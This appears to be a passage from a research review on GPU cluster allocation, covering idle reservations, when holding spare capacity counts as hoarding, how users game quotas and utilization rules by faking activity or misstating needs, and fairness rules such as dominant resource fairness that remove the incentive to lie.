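Only 74% of the cluster's A100 GPUs, 68% of its H800s and 63% of its A800s were allocated, yet the median task that needed eight GPUs waited 4.8 hours. Duan and colleagues attribute this to scattered placement and fluctuating demand. When most jobs need an entire eight-GPU machine, a job using one GPU can make the other seven unusable for them.

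The organizations sharing the cluster varied in how steady their demand was. One requested between 74 and 86 GPUs over the period, so a permanent reservation large enough for its peak would have left 12 idle when demand was lowest. Another requested between 67 and 90, so the same kind of reservation would have left 23 idle, about a quarter of the total. A third requested about 36% fewer GPUs at weekends. Lending between organizations could recover only part of this idle capacity, because all of them were busiest between 10 a.m. and midnight.

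Alibaba already offered idle GPUs to low-priority "spot" tasks, but the scheduler often preempted them. The eviction rate averaged about 50% over four weeks and peaked at 94%. GFS, the scheduler that Duan and colleagues put into production, forecasts a range for each organization's demand and adjusts the number of GPUs open to spot tasks accordingly. If it has to stop some tasks, it picks those that would lose the least work.

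The new scheduler, GFS, cut evictions by 33% and waiting times for spot tasks by 44%. It raised the allocation rate by 14.5%, and by 22.8% at best. The estimated gain is about $460,000 a month, or roughly $45 for each GPU in the cluster. However, GFS is designed to improve allocation rather than utilization, so it leaves alone GPUs that a high-priority job holds but does not use.

The largest recent trace comes from an Alibaba cluster studied by Li and colleagues that grew from 111,321 to 155,410 GPUs over about six months. According to Zhang and Liao's summary of the findings, the cluster's idle GPUs are scattered across machines, lack enough CPUs, are in the wrong part of the network for the waiting jobs, or are reserved by users. Only the reserved GPUs involve a tenant holding on to capacity.

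This trace also has rare information about users' choices. High-priority users at Alibaba can put a job on "Standby", which releases its GPUs but keeps its software in place so that it can resume later. The hourly records mark when a job is in this state, so a researcher could count how often users release GPUs voluntarily, although Zhang and Liao's analysis leaves these records out. Hourly records are too coarse to show the gaps of a few seconds that Lei and colleagues measured on their academic cluster.

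### Slow code or idle holding

Finding out why GPUs are underused usually requires reading the code. Gao, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study on Low GPU Utilization of Deep Learning Jobs*, did this for 400 jobs on an internal Microsoft platform and found 706 problems. They sampled the jobs at random from those submitted over ten days in August 2021 that had finished and averaged 50% GPU utilization or less. Two researchers independently reviewed each job's scripts, logs and usage data, and they asked the submitter about complicated cases.

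| Source of the problem | Number | Share | Most common example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling data | 325 | 46.03% | Slow copying from main memory to the GPU |
| Model settings and saving | 319 | 45.18% | Processing too little data at a time |
| The job itself | 34 | 4.82% | A person working interactively |
| Software libraries | 28 | 3.97% | Using a library function incorrectly |

Most of the problems were therefore in the code, and the researchers judged that small changes would fix 85% of them. One job, for example, took an average of 168 seconds for each pass through its data, and for 96 of those seconds the GPU waited while the job saved a copy of the model. Saving the copy in the background would have let the GPU keep working.

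The 34 problems with the job itself are the most similar to idle reservations. In 15 cases, a person was working interactively and using the GPU only occasionally. Nine jobs kept their GPUs after finishing their work, six requested more GPUs than they used, and four didn't need a GPU. These problems affected at most 34 of the 400 jobs, or 8.5%, since some jobs may have had more than one.

Gao and colleagues give mostly mundane explanations for these cases. One job held eight GPUs but used only four because someone had typed 4 instead of 8 in a setting. Another held eight GPUs for ten minutes after training ended. Its developer had added the delay to give the results time to upload, without realizing that the program already waited for the upload to finish.

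The 4.82% probably understates how much GPU time people lost by holding idle GPUs, because it is a share of problems rather than hours, and a single case of holding can waste far more time than a typical coding problem. One interactive job held four GPUs for about 252 minutes at under 1% utilization, wasting almost 17 GPU-hours. Over the same period, the single-GPU job that kept stopping to save its model would have lost about 2.4 GPU-hours.

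Gao and colleagues excluded jobs that were still running, had failed or had been terminated, because those jobs might not have shown all their problems yet. That makes sense for a study of code, but it also removes any session that its owner left open until somebody shut it down, a habit that Carver and colleagues describe among notebook users.

The Microsoft and Adobe results are compatible because they describe different kinds of work. On a platform for unattended jobs, low utilization comes mainly from slow code, while on a notebook platform it comes mainly from sessions that hold GPUs without using them. A company with both kinds of work can't apply either percentage to its whole cluster and would have to measure the two separately.

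### Why the holder kept the GPUs

A cluster trace records which GPUs users requested and how much they used them, but not why they requested them or which ones they would have kept if they had to pay for them themselves.

If a notebook session holds eight GPUs for a week and never uses them, the log records eight GPUs requested and none used, whatever the reason. The owner might have forgotten about the session, copied the number eight from a colleague's settings, been waiting for data that arrived late, or wanted to keep the GPUs from another team before a deadline.

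Asking people helps, as it did with the developer who had added the ten-minute delay. But people are more likely to admit to a misunderstanding than to keeping GPUs from their colleagues, so interviews would probably overcount mistakes and undercount hoarding.

Changes in behavior over time would be better evidence. If a team released most of its idle GPUs as soon as the company began charging for them, it had probably been holding more than it thought were worth paying for. If its idle GPUs increased whenever the queue grew longer, it was probably worried that it couldn't get them back if it released them. That worry could be reasonable if the next wait might last two days.

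## When an idle reservation is insurance and when it is hoarding

A team that holds spare GPUs is insuring itself against running short. This becomes hoarding when the team holds more than it would if it had to bear the harm its idle GPUs cause everyone else. How much insurance makes sense depends on what the team fears, and some common fears are well founded.

### Fear of a future shortage

In early 2024, some employees in Amazon's retail unit went months without GPUs and projects could not launch, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Amazon's retail business resolves internal GPU capacity shortage*. Anyone who has been through that has a good reason to keep a few GPUs in reserve.

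Google saw the same fear with ordinary computers. *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* (Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues, 2015) describes the scheduler that ran nearly all of the company's cluster work, including Gmail and web search. Borg allocated processors, memory and disk space within groups of machines called cells, which had a median size of about 10,000 machines.

Users at Google bought quota for a set amount of each resource at a given priority, typically for some months. Borg rejected any job that exceeded its owner's quota. Higher-priority quota cost more. Google sold no more production-priority quota than a cell's machines could supply, so users who stayed within their quota at that priority could expect their jobs to run.

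Google encouraged users to buy only the quota they needed, but many bought more because it "insulates them against future shortages" as their products gain users. Google responded by overselling quota at lower priorities, and it gave every user an unlimited amount at the lowest. Borg accepted these lowest-priority jobs, ran them where there was room, and killed them if higher-priority work needed the space. Some waited a long time, since unlimited quota did not guarantee a machine. But machines set aside for production quota that nobody was using could now do useful work.

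Overselling made overbuying less harmful but didn't remove the reason for it. Production quota was limited to what the machines could supply, so a user who bought too much could still prevent another from buying a guarantee. Verma and colleagues don't report how much production quota went unused, so we can't tell how much of the overbuying was hoarding. They do show that charging for quota doesn't necessarily stop people from buying too much.

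Early versions of Google's Borg isolated programs on the same machine poorly, so one program could slow down another. Some users requested more resources than they needed so that Borg would place fewer programs next to theirs, and in extreme cases they asked for machines of their own. Google later addressed the cause by improving the isolation.

### Long queues and slow restarts

People also keep GPUs because getting them back takes too long. On the 219-GPU university cluster in *DeepShare*, short jobs made up 62% of submissions. Their median run time was under 30 minutes, but their median wait was 47 minutes. A researcher who ran five such jobs in a day, and gave up the GPU after each, could expect to spend about three hours waiting between them. Keeping the GPU would save those three hours but make others in the queue wait longer, which gives them a reason to keep their GPUs too.

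Even without a queue, large models take time to load. *InstantInfer* (2026) measured startup times of about 50 seconds for language models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, 160 seconds for those with around 70 billion, and 300 seconds for those with more than 400 billion. Few chatbot users would wait five minutes for a reply, so the team running the largest models has to keep them loaded.

Cloud platforms avoid the startup delay for ordinary small programs by keeping each one running for a while after its last request. *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work* (2026) points out that doing this for many language models would occupy the GPUs they are supposed to share. Xiang (2025) gives an idea of the scale at Alibaba, where 94.1% of 779 models received only 1.35% of the requests but took up 17.7% of 30,000 GPUs, or about 5,300.

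Notebook users face a smaller version of the problem. *LooseLeaf* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that rebuilding a notebook's variables and software on a new GPU takes seconds to minutes, while the median GPU run lasts about eight seconds. The paper's system works out which variables and software the next run needs and loads them while the user is still editing the code. In tests with notebooks from Kaggle, a data science website, 95% to 98% of GPU runs started without a visible delay. The system used 43% to 70% fewer GPU-hours than one that gave each session its own GPU.

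Slow restarts also make Google's approach harder to copy. The median program on Borg started about 25 seconds after submission, while a handover at Runway takes 20 to 30 minutes.

### Requests sized for the peak

A job's resource needs often vary while it runs, but many schedulers require the user to request a fixed amount at the start. *UBIS*, by Kambatla, Yarlagadda and colleagues, shows the result on a cluster of 2,200 machines at Yahoo, where processor and memory use both stayed below 50% over a week, even when the scheduler had allocated the entire cluster. These figures cover CPUs and ordinary memory rather than GPUs, but GPU users also have to state their needs in advance.

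Kambatla and colleagues then measured four standard data-processing jobs, each made up of many tasks that received the same amount of memory. Average memory use was about half the peak for any task. Requesting less than that peak would have caused tasks to fail, so even a perfectly informed user would have left about half the memory unused.

Most users know much less than that. Many write a database query, which software turns into a series of jobs they never see. They have to choose one memory setting for the whole series. Some keep the default, some try different values until the query works, and others copy a setting from a query that may have needed more.

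A user who reserves enough memory for a job's peak isn't hoarding, because the job would fail with less, but a user who copies a setting that reserves more than that may be. If users had to pay for unused memory, more of them would probably find out how much their queries need.

The same planning for peaks explains much of Alibaba's spare capacity, which Li and colleagues call "defensive reservation". Google's important services also reserved capacity for rare surges, but Borg let other work use it in the meantime, so Google needed fewer machines. Verma and colleagues estimate that running production and other work in separate cells would have taken 20% to 30% more machines in the median cell.

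### Fear of losing unused quota

A team may also keep GPUs because it expects to lose any that it doesn't use. In July 2024, Amazon launched Project Greenland, a platform that tracks how much each project uses its GPUs and lets the company "claw back" chips for more urgent work. Taking back idle GPUs can free them for other teams, but it also gives a team with a quiet month a reason to run unnecessary jobs or even fake activity. Documented cases are hard to find because a team that does this looks busy.

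An operator can avoid creating the incentive. *DeepShare* gives priority to tenants that are getting less than their guaranteed share, which it measures as:

share received = guaranteed GPUs held ÷ the smaller of quota and current demand

*DeepShare* tested a rule that gives priority to the teams with the lowest scores. A team's score is the number of GPUs it has divided by the number it needs, counting need only up to its quota. A team with a quota of 32 that needs 8 GPUs and has 8 scores 1, the same as if it were using all 32, so it loses no priority by leaving 24 unused. If it needs 32 and has 24, its score drops to 0.75 and it moves ahead of teams with higher scores. Claiming to need 100 doesn't help, because the formula still counts only 32. The rule was tested in simulations and on 16 GPUs, which can't show whether people would trust it enough to release GPUs.

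### When sharing is worse than owning

Teams can have a good reason to distrust a shared cluster even if everyone follows the rules. Suppose the language and robotics teams at the hypothetical company are running 25 small jobs, each on one GPU. The cluster has 25 nodes with four GPUs each, and the scheduler has put one job on every node. That leaves 75 GPUs free, but no node has all four free.

The vision team now submits a job that needs four GPUs on the same node. The team has a quota of 32 and is using none of it, yet the job can't start. If the team had eight nodes of its own, which also hold 32 GPUs, the job would start immediately.

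*HiveD* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2020) calls this the "sharing anomaly", in which a tenant waits longer in a shared cluster than it would in a private one with the same number of GPUs. A quota guarantees a number of GPUs, but many training jobs also need those GPUs to be close together. In one of the paper's examples, a job runs 40% slower when its GPUs are on different switches within a machine, and five times slower when they are in different machines. The vision team could accept four scattered GPUs, but it might therefore be better off waiting.

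The researchers found the anomaly in all three schedulers they tested. They also ran simulations with two months of jobs from a 2,232-GPU cluster with 11 tenants. Under heavy load, the extra wait exceeded 8,000 minutes, or more than five days.

Zhao and colleagues then simulated what would happen if tenants could leave with their GPUs. Two large tenants, which held 37% of the quota, would have had shorter average waits on their own. After they left, the other nine waited significantly longer in the smaller cluster. The researchers say real users were already going back to private clusters, though they don't say how many.

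HiveD fixes the problem by letting tenants reserve groups of neighboring GPUs, such as a whole eight-GPU machine. The scheduler always keeps enough groups intact to honor every reservation, but it doesn't permanently assign a particular machine to a tenant. If a small job needs one GPU, HiveD takes it from a machine already partly in use before breaking up an empty one. HiveD removed the anomaly in all the tests, and Microsoft had already used it for over a year on more than 1,000 GPUs.

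Placement is still a problem in newer clusters. Li and colleagues calculated that the free A100s in Alibaba's large cluster could fit eight 128-GPU jobs if each job could spread across several network switches, but none if each had to stay on one switch. A team there that refuses to give up a block of GPUs on one switch may be doing so because it would be hard to get another.

But private clusters are expensive. According to Verma and colleagues, giving Google's largest users their own cells would have required 20% to 150% more machines. Teams in a shared cluster can often use the same spare machines at different times, whereas each private cluster needs its own.

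### How many GPUs a team should hold

A simple model can separate insurance from hoarding. Suppose a team is equally likely to need any number of GPUs from 0 to 100, and must choose its reservation before it knows its need. Each GPU it needs but doesn't have costs it $9 an hour in delayed work, and each GPU it holds but doesn't need costs it *c* dollars an hour, perhaps as an internal charge. Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after a newspaper seller who must decide each morning how many papers to buy.

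The team should add a GPU to its reservation as long as the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost. Let *p* be the chance that the team's existing reservation already covers its demand. Another GPU then costs *c* with probability *p* and saves $9 with probability 1 − *p*. The team should stop when the two balance:

*c* × *p* = 9 × (1 − *p*), which gives *p* = 9 ÷ (9 + *c*)

If an idle GPU costs the team $1 an hour, *p* is 0.9, so the team reserves 90 GPUs. Nine times out of ten its demand is below 90, and it then has 45 idle GPUs on average. The rest of the time no GPUs are idle, so the overall average is 40.5 idle GPUs.

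| Cost of an idle GPU per hour | GPUs reserved | Idle on average | Missing on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| $1 | 90 | 40.5 | 0.5 |
| $3 | 75 | 28.1 | 3.1 |
| $9 | 50 | 12.5 | 12.5 |

Now suppose other teams with equally valuable work are always waiting. Each idle GPU costs them $9 an hour, but the team holding it pays only $1. If that team had to pay the full $9, it would reserve 50 GPUs and leave 12.5 idle on average. The 40 GPUs it reserves beyond those 50 are hoarding, but the 12.5 idle ones are reasonable insurance even with a queue.

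Reserving 90 makes sense for the team because its own costs average $45 an hour, compared with $125 if it reserved only 50. But when the cost to the waiting teams is included, reserving 90 costs $369 an hour and reserving 50 costs $225. The company loses $144 an hour because the team doesn't pay for the delays it causes.

Hoarded GPUs aren't always idle. In this example, the team uses the 40 extra GPUs about 30% of the time. Keeping them still counts as hoarding because other people would have used them more.

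The amount of hoarding also depends on how unpredictable demand is. One organization on the Alibaba cluster described earlier requested between 74 and 86 GPUs. If every number in that range were equally likely, it would reserve about 85 at a cost of $1 and 80 at a cost of $9, so ignoring everyone else would lead it to hold only about five GPUs too many.

The model assumes that being short by one GPU does the same harm whether the team needs 10 or 100, but a training job that needs 40 GPUs may not start at all with 39. It also assumes that nobody else can use a reserved GPU while it is idle. If the operator can lend the GPU out and return it promptly, a large reservation does much less harm to others.

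### Applying the definition

Suppose a team that runs a chatbot needs 60 GPUs during the day and 20 at night, and it holds all 60 around the clock. If nobody else wants GPUs at night, keeping the 40 idle ones is sensible because it doesn't delay anyone's work. If other jobs are waiting, whether the team should keep them depends on whether it could get them back by morning. Kafonek and Dorsey describe a system at Runway that lends out idle reserved GPUs and reclaims them when the owner needs them. If the chatbot team refused to lend its GPUs through such a system, it would probably be hoarding most of the 40, though it might still need a few for a sudden surge. Without a reliable way to get the GPUs back, the team could reasonably keep many more.

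A harder case is a team that needs 40 GPUs for a training run in two weeks and starts holding them now, which leaves them idle for 13,440 GPU-hours. If the cluster limits every job to two days, the operator could stop placing new jobs on those nodes two days before the run and have them free in time. At most 1,920 GPU-hours would then be idle. If other people are waiting, holding the GPUs for the other 11,520 GPU-hours is hoarding. But if jobs can run for several weeks, as some do at Alibaba, the team may have to start collecting GPUs early. Doing so would be hoarding only if the team had turned down a dependable booking for the later date.

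A notebook that someone forgot to close also fits the definition of hoarding, because its owner would almost certainly close it if they were billed every hour. The word may sound like an accusation, but the definition depends only on how much people hold, whatever their intent. The best response to forgetfulness is a reminder or an automatic shutdown, which would do little to discourage someone deliberately keeping GPUs from colleagues.

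Some notebooks never need a GPU. Wu and colleagues collected 5,004 notebooks by searching for terms related to AI and GPUs, and used two language models to label the code that needed a GPU. They found no such code in 37% of the notebooks. A session running one of these notebooks should not reserve a GPU, however little an idle one costs.

Finally, a team might keep a GPU busy with pointless calculations so that the operator doesn't take it away. The GPU isn't idle by the usual activity measures, but the team is still hoarding it, because it wouldn't pay the full cost of running work it doesn't want. The team is also gaming the rules by faking activity. In the model, only useful work counts as demand.

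### When the cost to others is unknown

Operators rarely know how much other people lose when a GPU sits idle. The length of the queue is a poor guide, because it may include jobs that releasing the GPU wouldn't help. *Queue-Theoretic Admission Control for Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters* (2026) shows that a queue can contain jobs that will never start under the cluster's current configuration, even if all the others finish.

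But operators often don't need to know exactly what an idle GPU costs. In the model, a reservation of 90 GPUs is right only if an idle GPU costs $1 or less. An operator who knows only that the cost is between $6 and $13.50 can still tell that 90 is too many, because the right reservation is between 40 and 60.

If the cost could be anywhere from $1 to $9, the operator can compromise on a reservation of 67 GPUs, which costs about $26 an hour more than the best choice at either extreme. Reserving 90 when the true cost is $9 adds $144 an hour, and reserving only 50 when it is $1 adds $80. These figures still depend on the team's estimate of its own needs, which it may exaggerate.

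Operators can also learn how much users value their reserved GPUs by offering money for their release. Alibaba gives high-priority users a rebate for GPUs they put on Standby, and users release up to 10,000 GPU-hours around midnight. A user who accepts the rebate presumably values the GPU at that hour less than the money. Low-priority jobs use 90% of the released time on average, and their owners pay a discounted rate for it, so GPUs that their holders didn't need were still worth something to other people.

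Operators learn less from users who decline the rebates, because those users might have urgent work, doubt that they would get their GPUs back in time, or not have noticed the offer. An operator that can't tell whether anyone else could have used a GPU can still record the reservation as idle, but doesn't have enough evidence to call it hoarding.

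## How users game quotas and utilization rules

Gaming means misstating needs or faking activity to gain or keep an allocation. It overlaps with hoarding, but either can happen without the other. A team that openly keeps 40 idle GPUs may be hoarding without deceiving anyone. Lying to get 40 GPUs is gaming, even if the team has urgent work for all of them.

Users can game quotas and utilization rules because operators can't see what a job needs. Operators rely on what users tell them and on a few measurements, and users can distort both. Users can misstate at least six things. In the table, "documented" means only that someone has reported users doing it, which is weak evidence of how common it is.

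| What the user misstates | Example | Evidence that users do it |
|---|---|---|
| Type of resource | Running one kind of work in capacity meant for another | Documented |
| Amount | Requesting more than a program needs, to keep other programs off the machine | Documented on Google's Borg |
| Run time | Requesting 24 hours for a two-hour job | Mismatch documented, but much of it is error |
| Priority | Marking routine work as urgent | Possible |
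| Identity | Opening several accounts to collect several shares | Possible |
| Activity | Running pointless calculations so that a machine looks busy | Documented |

### Two cases from shared clusters

In *Dominant Resource Fairness*, Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues (2011) set out to design a scheduler that users could not gain anything by deceiving. They had heard of two real cases of users deceiving schedulers.

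One cloud provider ran MapReduce, a system for processing large data sets in two stages. Map tasks work through separate pieces of the data, and reduce tasks combine the results. Each task takes up one slot, and the provider set separate quotas for map slots and reduce slots. Some users found that the map quota was low, so they wrote their programs to do map work in the reduce slots.

One search company gave dedicated machines to users who could keep them busy to a certain level, such as 80%. Some users reached the target by running busy-loops, which are instructions that repeat without doing anything useful.

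These cases call for different responses. The MapReduce users had real work to run, and the provider may have set the map quota too low. The busy-loop users were claiming machines that their real work didn't justify, so they were probably hoarding as well as gaming the rules. Neither description gives the number of users or machines involved.

### Making an idle GPU look busy

GPU users can now download a tool, *Keep GPU*, that does the same job as those busy-loops. It occupies some of a GPU's memory and runs small calculations so that the scheduler registers the GPU as active while the user prepares data or fixes a bug. Its developers write that the cost of losing a reservation "can dwarf the cost of a tiny keep-alive loop". That may well be true for the user on a cluster with a two-day queue, but the comparison leaves out the longer wait for everyone else in the queue.

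A similar tool, *doma* (TideDra, 2025), holds idle GPU memory and keeps utilization at a chosen level to prevent preemption.

Instead of running fake calculations, some users submit a job that only "sleeps", waiting and doing nothing. The scheduler sees a running job, and the user has a GPU ready whenever they want it. The National Research Platform's *Policies*, which govern a cluster that many research institutions share, make running such a job grounds for a ban. Braingeneers, a neuroscience research group, has a tool that checks for long sleep commands before submitting a job. A comment in Braingeneers' *Source code for spikelab.batch_jobs.policy* calls the check "a best-effort heuristic, not a security boundary".

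The University of Florida's *Idle GPU Policy and Guidance* includes the question of whether a user may run something just to keep a GPU from being idle. The answer begins, "Nice try, but no!" Operators probably write rules like these because they have encountered the problem.

How hard it is to fake activity depends on the rule:

- One alert at Princeton University counts a GPU as idle only if every reading during the job is zero. With a reading every 30 seconds or so, a 24-hour job produces about 2,880 readings, and a single one above zero is enough to escape the alert.
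- DICC (2026), a computing center at the University of Malaya, may cancel a job that uses less than 10% of its resources for a third of its run time. A 24-hour job could therefore be idle for almost eight hours.
- The National Research Platform's *Cluster Policies* expect GPU utilization above 40% and let each user have at most four pods (the units in which Kubernetes runs containers) that break this or similar limits.

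If an operator relies on the utilization figure from nvidia-smi, a loop that uses a tiny part of the chip can pass any threshold, including 40%.

A rule based on SM activity would be harder to cheat, because the fake work would have to fill much of the chip. But it would flag many honest users whose programs are small or inefficient. A stricter threshold could also push determined cheats to waste more electricity.

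### Claiming urgency or a second identity

If a scheduler always serves urgent work first, users have a reason to call their work urgent. *BoPF* (Le, Sun and colleagues, 2019) tested such a scheduler on 40 machines, with one queue for urgent short jobs and another for long batch jobs. The urgent jobs finished in 130 seconds on average while they were small. When the researchers increased the urgent queue's demand, the batch queue no longer got its fair share, and the scheduler did not penalize the urgent queue. The test shows that users could exploit this kind of scheduler, but it did not observe users doing so.

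Le and colleagues' scheduler limits how much urgent work can go ahead of other jobs. If three queues share 100 GPUs and one has a burst of urgent work every ten minutes, its fair share is about 333 of the 1,000 GPU-minutes available in that time. If each burst fits within that share, the queue can get a guarantee of fast service. If its users request more, the queue still gets its long-term fair share but loses the guarantee. Users who exaggerate their needs could therefore lose fast service for their urgent work.

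A user would gain from having several accounts wherever the scheduler divides capacity by account. If four users share 100 GPUs equally, each gets 25. If one of them opens a second account, each of the five accounts gets 20, and that user has 40. Companies usually tie accounts to employees, so a team there is more likely to register the same project twice. At the National Research Platform, a second account might also give a user another four pods that can break the limits.

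### How common gaming is

Nobody appears to have published a measured rate of gaming on GPU clusters, including how often users run dummy jobs to escape idle-GPU limits. The evidence is mostly anecdotal and consists of a few reported cases, some operators' rules and some publicly available software. The tool *doma* had 78 stars on GitHub by October 2025, but users star projects to bookmark them, so some of those stars may have come from people who never ran it.

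Utilization statistics can miss faked GPU activity. The University of Virginia reported in 2025 that many of its GPU jobs showed very low GPU use or none, but a job with well-faked activity wouldn't be among those with none. The Microsoft study of 400 jobs sampled only jobs with 50% utilization or less, so it would have excluded any job in which a busy-loop pushed the figure to 100%.

An operator could count the GPUs that nvidia-smi shows as fully busy while their SM activity stays near 1% for hours. Some badly written programs would look the same, so the count would give only an upper limit on faked utilization. Someone would have to check what each job was running to identify the actual fakes.

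Surveys might also help, but even those about ordinary habits have been small. Schlagkamp, Ferreira da Silva and colleagues (2016) analyzed a 53-item questionnaire on how people use computer clusters, which 23 users at TU Dortmund University answered. A sample that small would be of little use for estimating how many users cheat, even if every cheater admitted it.

### Padding and bad guesses

A user who requests 24 hours for a two-hour job is often trying to keep the job from being killed early, rather than gaming the scheduler. The scheduler uses the requested time both to predict when the job will end and to decide when to kill it. If a user thinks a job will take between two and six hours, it is sensible to request six, even though the job will probably finish sooner.

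In *Modeling User Runtime Estimates*, Tsafrir, Etsion and Feitelson examined logs from several supercomputers and found that about 90% of jobs used one of only 20 runtime estimates, typically round ones such as ten minutes or an hour. On one machine, 24% of jobs requested the maximum of 18 hours. They suggest that users often don't know how long a job will take and request extra time because the scheduler kills any job that runs over.

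Overstating a job's run time is a poor way to game a scheduler because it makes the job harder to backfill into gaps in the schedule. Understating the run time could get the job into a gap sooner, but the scheduler would then kill it before it finished.

Lee, Schwartzman and colleagues (2004), in *Are User Runtime Estimates Inherently Inaccurate?*, tested how much of the error in users' run-time estimates came from caution. They asked supercomputer users for new estimates, with no risk that the scheduler would kill a job for exceeding them, and offered a reward for accuracy. About half of the users gave a better estimate than before, but average accuracy did not improve substantially.

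If users had known their run times and padded them mainly to protect their jobs, accuracy should have risen sharply, so much of the error seems to come from ignorance. The half who improved may have been padding before, or the reward may have made them think harder. The study is a good reason not to treat inaccurate time requests at Princeton University as widespread gaming. The university has software that can email users who request far more GPU time than they use, which is a reasonable way to handle poor estimates.

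This result may not apply to other kinds of requests, because someone who can't predict how long a program will run may still know that it uses two GPUs rather than eight.

### A sharing rule that makes lying pointless

An operator can avoid some of these problems by using a strategy-proof sharing rule, under which no user can gain useful capacity by misreporting their needs, whatever the other users report.

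Under max-min fairness, users gain nothing by overstating their needs when they share a single resource and those needs stay the same. The policy divides the resource equally, gives nobody more than they request, and splits the remainder among those who want more. If three teams share 100 GPUs and one needs only 20, the other two get 40 each. The team that needs 20 could claim to need more and get 33, but it would have no use for the extra 13.

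Most jobs also need CPUs and memory, in proportions that vary by job. Dominant resource fairness (DRF), a rule proposed by Ghodsi and colleagues, extends max-min fairness to such jobs. A user's dominant resource is the one they hold the largest share of, and DRF equalizes these shares across users as far as possible.

Suppose two users share 9 CPUs and 18 GB of memory. Each of user 1's tasks needs 1 CPU and 4 GB, which is 1/9 of the CPUs and 2/9 of the memory, so its dominant resource is memory. Each of user 2's tasks needs 3 CPUs and 1 GB, which is 1/3 of the CPUs and 1/18 of the memory, so its dominant resource is CPUs. If user 1 runs *x* tasks and user 2 runs *y*, DRF requires:

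equal dominant shares: (2/9) × *x* = (1/3) × *y*, which gives *x* = 1.5 × *y*

no more than 9 CPUs: *x* + 3 × *y* = 9

The solution gives user 1 three tasks and user 2 two tasks. User 1 then has 12 of the 18 GB and user 2 has 6 of the 9 CPUs, so each has a dominant share of two-thirds. All the CPUs are in use, and 4 GB of memory is left over.

In practice, the scheduler starts a task for the user with the smallest dominant share whenever there is room, so it doesn't need to solve equations. Here it would alternate between the two users, starting with user 1, until user 1 had three tasks and user 2 had two.

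Now suppose user 1 lies and claims that each task needs 2 CPUs. DRF charges it for the extra CPUs, and both users' dominant shares fall to one half. User 1 gets 4.5 CPUs and 9 GB, but its tasks still need 4 GB each, so it can run only 2.25 of them (the fraction is an average over time). Other lies don't work any better:

| What user 1 claims to need per task | What it gets | Tasks it can run |
|---|---|---|
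| 1 CPU and 4 GB (the truth) | 3 CPUs and 12 GB | 3 |
| 2 CPUs and 4 GB | 4.5 CPUs and 9 GB | 2.25 |
| 1 CPU and 6 GB | 2.25 CPUs and 13.5 GB | 2.25 |
| 1 CPU and 2 GB | 4.5 CPUs and 9 GB | 2.25 |

Some other plausible rules reward lying. One gives each user half of everything and lets them trade. In the same two-user example, Ghodsi and colleagues show that user 2 can raise its share of the CPUs from 55% to 60% by claiming to need 2 GB per task instead of 1. But protecting against lying can leave some capacity unused. When both users are honest, this market uses all the CPUs and memory, while DRF leaves 4 GB idle.

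Users can also game a scheduler that tries to maximize utilization by overstating what their tasks need. Suppose two users share 100 CPUs and 100 GB of memory, and each task needs 1 CPU and 2 GB. The memory runs out while half the CPUs are still free. If one user claims to need 2 CPUs per task, that user's tasks appear to use up both resources, so the scheduler prefers them. Reported utilization goes up, but the cluster does no extra work.

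DRF would have prevented the MapReduce trick, because it counts CPUs and memory instead of named slots. If the scheduler measures what each user consumes, a busy-loop also counts against the user who runs it. But DRF's guarantee against gaming covers only the sharing rule, so if an operator also takes away GPUs that look idle, users again have a reason to fake activity.

### Where the guarantee stops

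Parkes, Procaccia and Shah point out in *Beyond Dominant Resource Fairness* that DRF's guarantee assumes users need resources in fixed proportions. When user 1 claimed to need 6 GB per task, it received 13.5 GB instead of 12. The extra memory didn't help, because user 1 had too few CPUs to match. But if it could have used that memory to speed up its tasks, for example by storing data it would otherwise have to fetch again, lying might have helped.

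Basic DRF also treats the cluster as one big machine. Wang, Li and Liang (2014), in *Dominant Resource Fairness in Cloud Computing Systems with Heterogeneous Servers*, split the same 9 CPUs and 18 GB between two servers, one with 1 CPU and 14 GB and the other with 8 CPUs and 4 GB. User 1 can then run only one task on each server, so it can't run the three tasks that DRF allocates to it. Wang and colleagues designed a version for clusters with different kinds of servers and proved that users still can't gain by exaggerating their needs, even when they coordinate.

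The most important assumption for hoarding is that spare capacity is worth nothing to its holder. Suppose two teams share ten GPUs under max-min fairness, and this week one needs two and the other needs eight. If both are honest, each gets what it needs. If the less busy team claims to need five, it gets five, leaving it three to spare in case of a surge. The team gains nothing from lying if spare GPUs are worthless to it, but it benefits if they have even a little value as insurance.

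A better rule can't completely fix this. *Credit Fairness* (Zahedi and Freeman, 2026) cites a proof that if users get some value from capacity beyond their needs, a rule that doesn't know future demand can't be both strategy-proof and Pareto efficient. A rule is Pareto efficient if it leaves no way to make one user better off without making another worse off. Teams that want spare GPUs as insurance value extra capacity in this way, so no such rule can guarantee both properties for them.

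### When needs change over time

A team's needs also change from week to week. If an operator divides a cluster once and never adjusts the split, a team can gain by exaggerating its needs, even if spare capacity is worthless to it. *Karma* (Vuppalapati, Fikioris and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which three users share six units of a resource over five periods. One user needs one unit at first, then nothing for two periods, then several. It gets three units of useful capacity in total if it reports its initial need honestly, but five if it claims to need two units at the start. A team that negotiates its GPU quota once a year has much the same incentive.

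The operator can remove that incentive by reallocating the resource every period, but then a user who lends capacity gets nothing in return. Zahedi and Freeman imagine three users who each contribute one unit per period and need six units in total over three periods. Two of them need two units in each period, while the third needs nothing in the first two periods and six units in the last. Under max-min fairness, the first two users get four units each and the third gets only one.

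The third user would also have ended up with one useful unit if it had kept its own unit idle for the first two periods. Strategy-proofness means that the user can't gain by lying, but in this case it wouldn't lose anything either, so a slight worry about a surge would be enough to make it keep its unit.

An operator could instead give priority to whoever has received the least so far. Fikioris, Agarwal and Tardos (2022), in *Incentives in Dominant Resource Fair Allocation under Dynamic Demands*, proved that with a single resource, asking for too much never helps under this rule. Any units that a user can't use still count as received, so they lower its priority later. But asking for too little sometimes does help. In one of their examples, three users share eight units per period for three periods, and user 1 pretends to need nothing in the first:

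| User | True needs | Receives if user 1 is honest | Receives if user 1 lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8, 8, 8 | 4, 2, 3 (total 9) | 0, 4, 6 (total 10) |
| 2 | 8, 0, 8 | 4, 0, 5 (total 9) | 8, 0, 2 (total 10) |
| 3 | 0, 8, 0 | 0, 6, 0 (total 6) | 0, 4, 0 (total 4) |

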